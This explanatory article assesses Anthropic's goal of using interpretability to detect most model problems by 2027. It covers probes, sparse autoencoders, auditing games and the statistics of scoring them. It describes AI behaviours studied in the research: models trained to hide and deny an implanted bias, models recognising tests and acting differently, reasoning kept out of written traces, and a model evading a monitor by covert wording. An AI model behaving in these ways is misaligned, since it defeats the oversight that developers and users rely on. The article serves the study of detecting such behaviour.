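# Targets and forecasts for interpretability that reliably detects problems in AI models

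## What interpretability looks at and what an alignment audit is

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, rather than its outward behavior. Some researchers pursue it as basic science. Others want it for safety, because people who could read a model's internal workings might find a dangerous tendency before it did any damage. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Judging it requires some knowledge of the tools and of how researchers test whether they work.

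### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of arithmetic. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but not the network's billions of numerical settings, called weights. The training procedure adjusts those until the network does its job well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that developers need not understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do. Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software, where a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Nobody programmed a language model to prefer one word to another in a summary, so the reason for that preference has to be found in the weights rather than in a line of code.

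The weights stay fixed once training ends, but each time the model processes text, it computes a new list of numbers at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). These lists, called activations, are the nearest thing to a record of what the model is doing at that moment. A developer can copy them out in full, but they are hard to interpret because each number is the output of one neuron, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another and so interfere only a little.

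### Features, circuits and probes

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its first half turns an activation x into a far longer list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them below zero. Its second half tries to rebuild x by adding up fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

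x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the strengths. Because of the penalty, nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token, so a few directions have to account for the whole activation. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each stands for one concept.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When Anthropic turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. The set of features found was far from complete. Roughly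 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into their existence. A model that can follow a detective novel needs some way to represent lying, so an active deception feature may only mean that the text is about a liar. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers usually start from a transcript in which the model has already done something worrying, then look for the features active in it. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax, and the search is harder for an auditor who doesn't yet have a worrying transcript to start from.

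Features represent concepts, and circuit tracing tries to show how one leads to another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could have memorised the answer, or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its hard-to-read neurons, ran a version of the question through it, and drew a graph of which features drove which. "Dallas" features drove "Texas" features, and these, together with features for "capital", drove the ones that promote the word Austin. The graph also showed a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route.

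Such a graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the team changed features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, it answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label on a feature, because it shows that the intermediate step affects the answer. It is also hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. The Dallas result does not seem to be specific to one model or method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a similar Texas circuit in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using individual neurons rather than learned features.

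A probe is simpler than either. Researchers collect texts with and without some property, such as a request for help with hacking, and label them. They then record the model's activations on each text and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier takes little enough compute to run on every conversation, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has already put probes into production. But a probe can only find what somebody thought to label, and it may rely on a signal that correlates with the property but that the model itself doesn't use. Probes also don't transfer well to other models or policies. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements one fixed policy for one model.

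Headline scores for probes need care. A common one, the AUROC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly drawn bad case above a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *AgentDecept* (2026) a probe for falsification scores 0.979. Set to raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless turns, it catches 56.8% of the transcripts that contain falsification; at 1% it catches 18.9%. (The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. So this is not quite a case of catching a deceiver from its own internals.)

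### White-box and black-box methods

All these tools are white-box methods, which read a model's activations or weights. Some also alter the activations to see what changes. Black-box methods use only inputs, outputs and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey classes the step-by-step reasoning that current models write before answering as black-box. This makes sense because the reasoning is text the model produces, and the model can leave things out of it. White-box work also requires access to the model's internals, so for the leading closed models, the developer has to do the work or give someone else access.

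Many faults can be found by watching how a model behaves. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes, for example, will make them in front of a tester. Deception is harder to detect this way because a deceptive model's outward behaviour can't be trusted. Amodei compares testing for it by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists: the answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Training makes this worse, since it rewards models for looking well behaved. Amodei therefore wants interpretability to serve as an independent check and warns developers against training on its outputs. By contrast, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* proposes investigating probe scores as a training signal, while acknowledging that nobody yet knows how such probes hold up against a model that tries to evade them.

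The other problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave worse because it reasons that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a pool of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three closed model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's). The newest models tested from those families were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so today's models probably do better.

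Those scores measure what a model can tell when asked, but not whether it raises the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose explicit remarks about being tested, in its written reasoning, rose from 20% to 80% over training. Such figures are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a tool that translates activations into text and found such unstated recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Several teams cited by Li and colleagues altered the activations that encode awareness of a test, which changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

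Black-box methods are still useful. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, interviewed 25 experts for a report in May 2026. The report's summary page, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, and most of the techniques it lists are black-box. The report itself, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), calls white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Those losses have since begun to appear. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

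### Audits and auditing games

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or tendencies that its developer did not intend. Taylor separates auditing, which developers mostly do before release, from monitoring a model in use and from investigating an incident afterwards. An audit of a real model is hard to judge because nobody knows the correct answer. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something.

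Researchers work around this with model organisms, which in auditing are models deliberately trained to have a known problem. In biology, the term covers species such as fruit flies and mice, which many laboratories study in depth so that results carry over. Sharkey and colleagues use the term more broadly, much as biologists do, for networks that the whole field could share. In an auditing game, one team implants a problem in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Amodei's essay describes an early game in which several teams found the problem, some with the help of interpretability tools.

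The following game is invented, but its methods come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The organisers want a model that quietly favours a fictional shipping company, Corvane Freight, whenever a user asks it to compare carriers. They write 3,000 conversations in which an assistant does this, add 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model behaves normally elsewhere, and train the model on all of them. (They could instead train it on thousands of made-up documents describing a model with this habit, a method that produced models that were easier to audit in *AuditBench*.) They then ask the model new shipping questions and score its answers to check whether it learned the habit.

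At this stage the model often reveals the habit if someone asks about it directly, which would make the game too easy. So the organisers collect the prompts that make it do this, rewrite the replies to remove the admission, and train the model on those as well. They also write a description of the habit and keep it secret.

The investigators receive the model, a fixed budget and a set of tools. One group can only chat with the model, while another can also look at its sparse autoencoder features. When the budget runs out, each group submits its guesses, and a judge compares them with the locked description. In *AuditBench*, the investigator is an AI model that makes ten guesses, and a second model awards a success if any of them matches. This rule is generous, because a developer with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one is true. A judge can easily accept "it favours Corvane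 Freight" and reject "it flatters users", but must decide whether "its business advice is biased" is close enough, so a lenient judge can raise the success rate a good deal. The difference between the two groups' success rates matters most, because it shows what access to the internals added. A careful organiser would also include an unmodified model, to see whether the investigators report a problem there too.

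### What it means to detect a problem

"Detecting" a problem can mean flagging it or identifying it. For the freight model, a tool might report only that something odd happens inside the model on shipping questions, which flags a problem without identifying it. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a method of this kind, mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to raise an alarm when a model acts for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can describe them. The game above scores identifying the problem, as in "it favours Corvane Freight".

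To explain the cause of a habit, an investigator would also have to identify the training data that produced it, or the internal features that carry it, and then show by an intervention like the Texas-for-California swap that changing them changes the answers. A monitor, which runs while people use the model, is meant to catch single bad acts as they happen. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things a monitor should detect.

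A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A Corvane probe might catch every slanted comparison but miss a second habit that nobody had thought to label. An audit might identify the slanting exactly but leave the company unable to tell which of last week's customers got slanted advice. Weak tools can still be useful for flagging. Sharkey and colleagues note that a detector that can't distinguish a model recognising deception from a model committing it will at least fire on both.

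Claims about what interpretability will achieve differ in their dates and in how firmly they are made. Amodei's essay describes an aspiration with no deadline, a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults in a state-of-the-art model. Anthropic's 2027 target is a goal, and a company can sensibly set a goal that it has less than an even chance of reaching. Amodei also makes a forecast, a strong bet that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years of the essay, between 2030 and 2035. That forecast could prove correct even if Anthropic misses its 2027 goal.

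## Anthropic's 2027 target and Amodei's longer forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, Amodei mostly argues that more people should work on interpretability. He states the 2027 target in one sentence, in a passage telling researchers that this is an ideal time to join the field. He doesn't define the target's terms or say how to judge whether it has been met. The aspiration and the forecast appear earlier in the essay and differ from the target in both scope and date.

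| | Amodei's wording | Scope | Date | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspiration | a "brain scan" with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues" | a state-of-the-art model: lying, power-seeking, weakness to jailbreaks, cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more" | none ("long-run") | a hope |
| Company goal | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | "most" problems, in unspecified models | "by 2027" | a goal |
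| Personal bet | a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" | even very advanced AI | "within 5-10 years" | "would bet strongly", on the field's current trajectory |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.)

Amodei is betting on what he calls a true "MRI for AI". He compares it to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it is working, and he expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models. A developer who repeatedly scans a model and adjusts its training will eventually select for a model that passes the scan, a problem doctors don't have with MRIs. Amodei therefore says in a footnote that developers should limit their use of the scan within any one production run, as they would with a hidden exam.

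### Reasons for hope and for hurry

Amodei was optimistic mainly because the field had moved fast. From about 2014 to 2020, researchers studied image-recognition networks and found single neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. They could also see that the car neuron depended on detecting wheels underneath the car. Language models, which Anthropic began studying in 2021, were much harder to interpret because of superposition, and progress stalled until sparse autoencoders gave researchers a way around it. Feature maps and circuit tracing followed. Amodei writes that a year before the essay, Anthropic could not trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside one, and that it could now do both. The early auditing game also encouraged him.

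Amodei's own numbers also support a more pessimistic reading. Anthropic had found about 30 million features, at most about 3% of the billion or more concepts he suspects exist even in a small model. Work on circuits was further behind, since researchers had found only a small number by hand and Amodei expects a model to contain millions. His proposed solution is to automate the work, and Anthropic already used AI models to label features and was working on ways to find circuits automatically.

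The importance of the missing 97% depends on what the tool is for. A brain scan meant to find any problem in a model needs a nearly complete map, since the problem may lie in the unmapped part. One usable direction in the activations is enough for a probe that detects a single known kind of deception. Low coverage is therefore a bigger obstacle to the long-run aspiration than to the 2027 goal, provided that most problems are of kinds somebody has thought to look for.

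Amodei considered interpretability research urgent because he thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he explains that the phrase means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

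Amodei also hoped interpretability would settle a dispute over whether AI models would deceive people or seek power. In April 2025, he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of either outside somewhat artificial experiments, which left theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

Amodei proposed export controls on chips to gain time. If these gave democracies a lead of one or two years over China, they could use some of it to get interpretability ready, and he thought this could determine whether a working MRI for AI existed when AI reached transformative levels. But his earliest dates for very powerful AI, 2026 or 2027, are three to nine years before the window of his bet on interpretability, 2030 to 2035, so even a two-year lead wouldn't close the gap. The lead would make the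 difference only if very powerful AI came later than his earliest dates, or if interpretability came sooner than his bet requires.

### Whether the goal and the bet are consistent

Anthropic's 2027 target and Amodei's bet on success "within 5-10 years" don't strictly contradict each other, though the bet can seem to put success only in the 2030s. "Within 5-10 years" sets a latest date, so success in 2027 would win the bet early. The bet was also based on the field's current trajectory, which Amodei was trying to change. Anthropic was "doubling down", and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability too.

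The more natural way to reconcile the goal and the bet is by scope. The goal is to detect most problems, presumably in the models available in 2027, while the bet is about diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI. A tool that meets the goal might therefore still fall short of what the bet requires. For example, it might flag most cases in which a 2027 model deceives its users without showing why the model does it, and then stop working on that model's successor.

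This reconciliation works well if the models of 2027 are fairly modest. But Amodei thought they might amount to a "country of geniuses", in which case they would already be very advanced AI. Most of the difference in scope would then disappear, and Anthropic would have less than three years to do something close to what he forecast would take five to ten. The target is probably best read as an attempt to beat the forecast, which Amodei feared would come true too late.

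### What the goal leaves open

The goal is seven words long, not counting the date, and nearly every word has an easy reading and a hard one.

The target leaves unclear what counts as a success for "interpretability", because real investigations mix methods, and Amodei notes elsewhere in the essay that interpretability is not his only tool for reducing risk. If an auditor notices something odd in a transcript and then confirms it by looking at the model's features, a generous judge would count this as a success for interpretability, while a strict one would say that the black-box method found the problem. The word "can" also makes the target easier to meet. It refers to a capability rather than a practice, so a technique too slow or expensive to run on every new model might still qualify.

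The target does not specify a hit rate or a false alarm rate for "reliably". The word could mean that the method gives the same answer when a second team repeats the work, that it works across different models, or, most demandingly, that it works even on a model that is trying to hide something. Critics such as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, have been most doubtful about the last of these. "Detect" might require identifying the problem or only flagging that there is one.

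"Most" in the target should mean more than half, but it is unclear how to count the problems. Suppose people find 200 faults in a model during its first year of use, of which 180 are minor (bad arithmetic, clumsy formatting) and 20 are serious. A tool that would have caught 150 of the minor faults and none of the serious ones meets the target, because it finds 75% of the problems. A tool that would have caught 15 serious faults and nothing else finds 7.5% and misses the target, though any developer would prefer it. There is also no way to count the faults nobody has found, which an audit is meant to uncover.

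Amodei does not say exactly what counts as a "model problem." His list of what the brain scan should find ranges from power-seeking to the cognitive weaknesses of the model as a whole. Elsewhere in the essay, he hopes interpretability will show what dangerous knowledge a model has and set bounds on its errors in financial or safety-critical work. The goal is very broad if all of these count and much narrower if only hidden goals and deception do, though those cases are harder. He also does not specify whose models he means, or whether a method that works on a small research model would be enough.

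The deadline "by 2027" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means before 2027 begins, which leaves less than four weeks as of 5 December 2026. Many people would take it to include 2027 itself, which allows another twelve months. Anthropic's later Frontier Safety Roadmap gives exact dates, such as October 1, 2026 for an alignment goal and January 1, 2027 for a system that investigates attacks automatically.

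Amodei seems to have known how unsettled this was. In the same essay, he advises governments against requiring companies to perform an "AI MRI", partly because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". It is similarly unclear what would count as meeting Anthropic's goal.

### How the press and policy writers restated it

Most early coverage led with the 2027 target. The opening of TechCrunch's report, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reposted, stays close to Amodei's wording, describing a goal to "reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027", but omits the longer forecast. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, gives both dates but attaches the five to ten years to the "brain scans", which Amodei did not date. The mistake is easy to make because Amodei uses the MRI image for both that undated aspiration and the five-to-ten-year forecast.

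Headline writers tended to replace "detect" with "understand". The technology site ITdaily used the headline *Brain Scan for AI: Anthropic CEO Aims to Understand AI Models by 2027*, although the article states the goal correctly. AiNews.com's headline, *Anthropic CEO: We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027*, also makes a company's goal sound like a deadline for everyone. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic Aims to Demystify AI Black Boxes by 2027* (2025) understated the goal, describing it as a plan to make models' inner workings significantly more transparent, a standard that almost any progress would meet.

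The swap matters because a tool can detect a fault without explaining it, and researchers who understand a great deal about a model can still miss a fault in it. Anthropic could therefore reach its goal without understanding most of how its models work, and a reader who had seen only the headlines would think it had failed.

Strad, who summarised the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions neither date and describes a scan that would reliably check for "any misaligned behaviors". That goes well beyond Amodei's aspiration, which was a high probability of finding a wide range of issues.

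The longer forecast got more use in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* says that, by AI companies' own projections, reliably understanding what goes on inside models "could take 5–10 years". The memo cites only Amodei's essay for this, so it attributes one executive's forecast to AI companies in general. Amodei had also bet strongly on success within that time, whereas "could take" reads like a warning about delay.

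The memo doesn't mention the 2027 goal, and the omission helps its argument. It compares the five-to-ten-year forecast for interpretability with a forecast of human-level AI as early as 2027, and concludes that policymakers will have to choose between deploying powerful systems whose workings they can't inspect and falling behind. To avoid that choice, it proposes federal research funding, joint testing agreements and a preference for interpretable systems in government purchasing. If the memo had also reported that Anthropic hoped to detect most problems by 2027, the gap would have looked much smaller. The case for funding might still have held, since Anthropic could miss its goal, but readers would have had a fairer picture of how uncertain the timing was.

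### OpenAI's four-year goal

Before Anthropic set its 2027 target, OpenAI had set a similar goal for the same year. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team and a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, by July 2027. Superintelligence alignment here means getting AI much smarter than people to follow human intent.

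The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, discussed it on the AXRP podcast in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team first had to make this researcher trustworthy, and the researcher would then help solve the rest of the problem.

OpenAI proposed to check the team's work by automating two searches, one for problematic behaviour and one for "problematic internals", which it called automated interpretability. The team would then train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI proposed this test, which follows the same logic as an auditing game, almost two years before Amodei's essay.

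OpenAI's announcement was more specific than Anthropic's in two respects. It gave a loose definition of success, which included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem had been solved. It also committed 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team that computing power. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team and Leike had left, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. All this happened within eleven months of the announcement, with more than three years left before the deadline.

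Because OpenAI's team never got its promised computing power, its record is weak evidence about whether the science was possible. It is better evidence about how much a dated goal binds the company that sets it, and this goal did not bind OpenAI much. The comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic, which still had an interpretability team at work in December 2026 and had set itself a far smaller task. But Anthropic attached no figure to its goal like OpenAI's 20%, which outsiders could at least check.

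### What Amodei and Anthropic have said since

Amodei has continued to write about interpretability, apparently without repeating or withdrawing the 2027 goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says Anthropic already uses interpretability when it audits new models before release, looking for evidence of deception, scheming, power-seeking or a tendency to behave differently under evaluation. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding the part that will fail next month. He presents interpretability as one of several independent checks and gives no target date for it. The essay's dated goal is for training. Anthropic hoped to train Claude during 2026 to the point where it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

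Amodei's views on regulation and speed have changed more openly. In 2025 he wanted only light-touch rules, under which companies would disclose how they use interpretability to test models. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for mandatory third-party tests of the largest models and a government power to block their release. The proposal defines the tests by the risks they must cover, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it doesn't have to specify what an AI MRI is.

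In 2025 Amodei also doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now proposes one. He argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, says Amodei thinks interpretability is one of four areas that would benefit. The extra time is about as long as the lead he once hoped to get from export controls. His proposal is consistent with the 2027 target, though he presumably doesn't think the work is nearly finished.

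In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it." He did not say there how well people can do this now.

The interpretability team's statement of purpose, on Anthropic's research page, has no deadline either. The aim is to explain models' behaviour and use that understanding to find problems "that are hard to see from the outside". This drops the word "most", which is arguably an improvement, because a tool that finds most problems may only duplicate ordinary tests. Finding even a small share of all problems is worthwhile if ordinary tests would have missed them. In the team's update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey gives a time frame for the work but not for a result. The team now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, that is, by June 2028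 at the latest.

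## How the 2027 target could be scored

Amodei's sentence contains no number except the year, so anyone who wants to score the target has to supply the rest. The simplest test is one where somebody already knows the answers. It needs a set of models, some with a problem and some without, and a detection method that has to tell them apart. The hit rate H is the share of real problems that the method finds, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags:

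H = problems found ÷ problems present

F = sound models flagged ÷ sound models examined

For a monitor, the same formulas apply to single events, such as conversations.

A method can get a hit rate (H) of 100% by flagging every model, or a false alarm rate (F) of zero by flagging none. A definition of "reliably" therefore needs both a minimum H and a maximum F.

### False alarms when problems are rare

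Suppose a method has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and 5% of models have the problem it looks for. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the problem, and the method flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 135 flagged models, only 40, or about 30%, really have the problem. If b is the share of all models that have it, the general formula is

share of flagged models with the problem = bH ÷ (bH + (1 − b)F)

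Raising the hit rate to 100% would only increase the share of alarms that are correct from 30% to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 81%.

No developer has 1,000 new models to screen, but an audit might check one model for 1,000 possible bad behaviors, and the arithmetic would be the same. The results are much worse for monitors. If one conversation in 100,000 is bad, a monitor that catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 8 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones per million conversations.

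Measuring F is hard because every model has some problems. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted their habits in an ordinary open model, Llama 3.3 70B, without first removing the quirks it already had. An auditor who reports one of those quirks is correct, but a judge who checks only for the implanted habit would mark the report wrong. A fair judge would have to test each unexpected report before calling it a false alarm.

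### How many problems a test needs

Suppose auditors face n independent problems and find every one. If their true hit rate is p, the chance of a clean sweep is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a clean sweep would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Problems, all found | Lower bound on the hit rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
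| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |

Five straight successes are therefore just enough to support "most", if that means more than half. Supporting a hit rate of 90% takes 29 in a row. With one miss, auditors would need 7 successes out of 8 to support "more than half" and 45 out of 46 to support 90%.

These figures depend on the problems being independent. If four teams audit the same model, they are all looking for the same problem. All four will probably find it if it is easy, and they may all miss it if it is hard. Their results show how much auditors differ and how likely a fifth team would be to find that particular problem, but they count as only one sample for estimating how many kinds of problem the method can find.

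AI auditors make this mistake more tempting because they can repeat an audit cheaply. Sheshadri and colleagues have 56 models, but these share 14 behaviours, each implanted in four ways. They ran their auditor 16 times on each model with each tool, which makes 896 runs per tool and 64 per behaviour. Statisticians correct for such clustering with the formula

effective sample = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

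where N is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same behaviour. If ρ were 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the 896 runs would be worth about 28 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 14.

### Which problems count towards "most"

To score whether interpretability detects "most" problems, a judge needs to state which problems count. They could be a set of implanted problems, every fault that people report in a model's first year, or only the serious ones. Amodei's list of what a brain scan of a model should find includes deception, power-seeking and weakness to jailbreaks. Based on that list, the judge could instead require a tool to detect more than half of the problems of each kind, so that it couldn't pass by finding hundreds of jailbreaks and no deception.

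The judge also has to decide whether all problems count equally. With a weight w for each problem, the weighted hit rate is

weighted hit rate = total weight of problems found ÷ total weight of all problems

In the earlier example of 180 minor faults and 20 serious ones, the tool that found only minor faults scored 75% and the one that found only serious faults scored 7.5%. If a serious fault counts as much as 20 minor ones, the total weight is 580, and the scores become 26% and 52%. The first tool finds "most" problems only if a serious fault's weight is below 6, the second only if it is above 18, and neither does at weights from 6 to 18. A judge who sets the weight after seeing the results can decide which tool passes, so the rule has to specify it from the start. Publishing a separate hit rate for serious faults would avoid the need for a weight, though somebody would still have to decide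 which faults are serious.

Some definitions of a problem make it impossible to count the problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the definition of misalignment from Anthropic's August 2026 report. The definition covers a computation inside a model that could affect the output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would object to. Such a computation "need not be observable", and understanding it might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. This may well be the right thing to worry about, but using it as the denominator of a detection rate is circular, because counting the problems would require a better version of the tool being tested.

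Even with a narrower definition, nobody can directly count undiscovered problems, so hit rates on natural problems look too high. Suppose people know of 40 faults in a model and a tool found 30 of them, for a hit rate of 75%. If the model has another 20 undiscovered faults, the true hit rate is 50%, which isn't "most".

Auditors could estimate how many faults they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose two teams work separately on one model. The first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's faults, so perhaps it found two-thirds of all faults, which would put the total at 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about 5 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that a fault one team finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Both teams will tend to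 find the obvious faults, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any faults that neither team could have found.

### Implanted problems as stand-ins

If the organisers implant problems in a model, they know exactly which problems they put in and can count them. But the hit rate then covers only implanted problems, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

There are good reasons to expect planted problems to be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a habit changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural problem may be spread more widely. Organisers also tend to choose habits that can be described in one sentence, and the auditors know there is something to find. However, organisers often train the model not to admit its habit, which makes the game harder than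 an audit of a model that misbehaves openly. A developer investigating a natural problem may also have user complaints to guide the search.

The training recipe alone makes a large difference to the success rate. In the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, the average was 51% for the easiest recipe and 22% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours. They don't know which recipe best resembles future models, so they recommend testing on many. The research agenda in UK AISI's *Interpretability* lists a broader open problem, which is how to argue that a lie-detection technique developed on current models will work on later ones.

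Deception detectors are also hard to score because a judge needs examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks such examples, and they consider this the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They focus on strategic deception, where the deceiver acts because of what somebody else will come to believe. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that catches it every time may still miss strategic deception.

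Labelling transcripts by the model's written reasoning only partly works. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is clear. But if the judge treats every other transcript as honest, a white-box tool that catches unwritten deception will be scored as raising a false alarm, even though catching it is what people want the tool to do. Natural cases can be just as ambiguous. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. This could be a plan to conceal something or a reflex that training happened to reward.

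Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently check whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic ones, not that they will fail. A judge can avoid part of this problem by scoring a behaviour that people can verify, such as telling a user that a test passed when it failed, without deciding what the model intended. The result would show how often the detector catches false reports, and it would be a mistake to present it as a hit rate for scheming.

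### Measuring what white-box tools add

The added value A is the difference that white-box tools make to the hit rate:

A = H with both kinds of tool − H with black-box tools only

Here is an invented trial. The organisers prepare 40 models, each with a different implanted problem, and assign two teams to each model by lot. One team gets black-box tools only. The other gets the same tools plus white-box ones, and both have the same number of hours. The results are:

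| | Black-box team found it | Black-box team missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team with both kinds found it | 18 | 8 |
| Team with both kinds missed it | 3 | 11 |

The teams with both kinds of tool found 26 of the 40 problems (65%) and the black-box teams found 21 (52.5%), so the added value is 12.5 percentage points. This is the eight problems that only the teams with both kinds of tool found, minus the three that only the black-box teams found. Counting all eight, or 20 points, would overstate the added value, because two teams with identical tools would also get different results on some models by luck. Extra tools can also do harm. Sheshadri and colleagues describe agents that followed a noisy tool's false leads and neglected approaches that would have worked.

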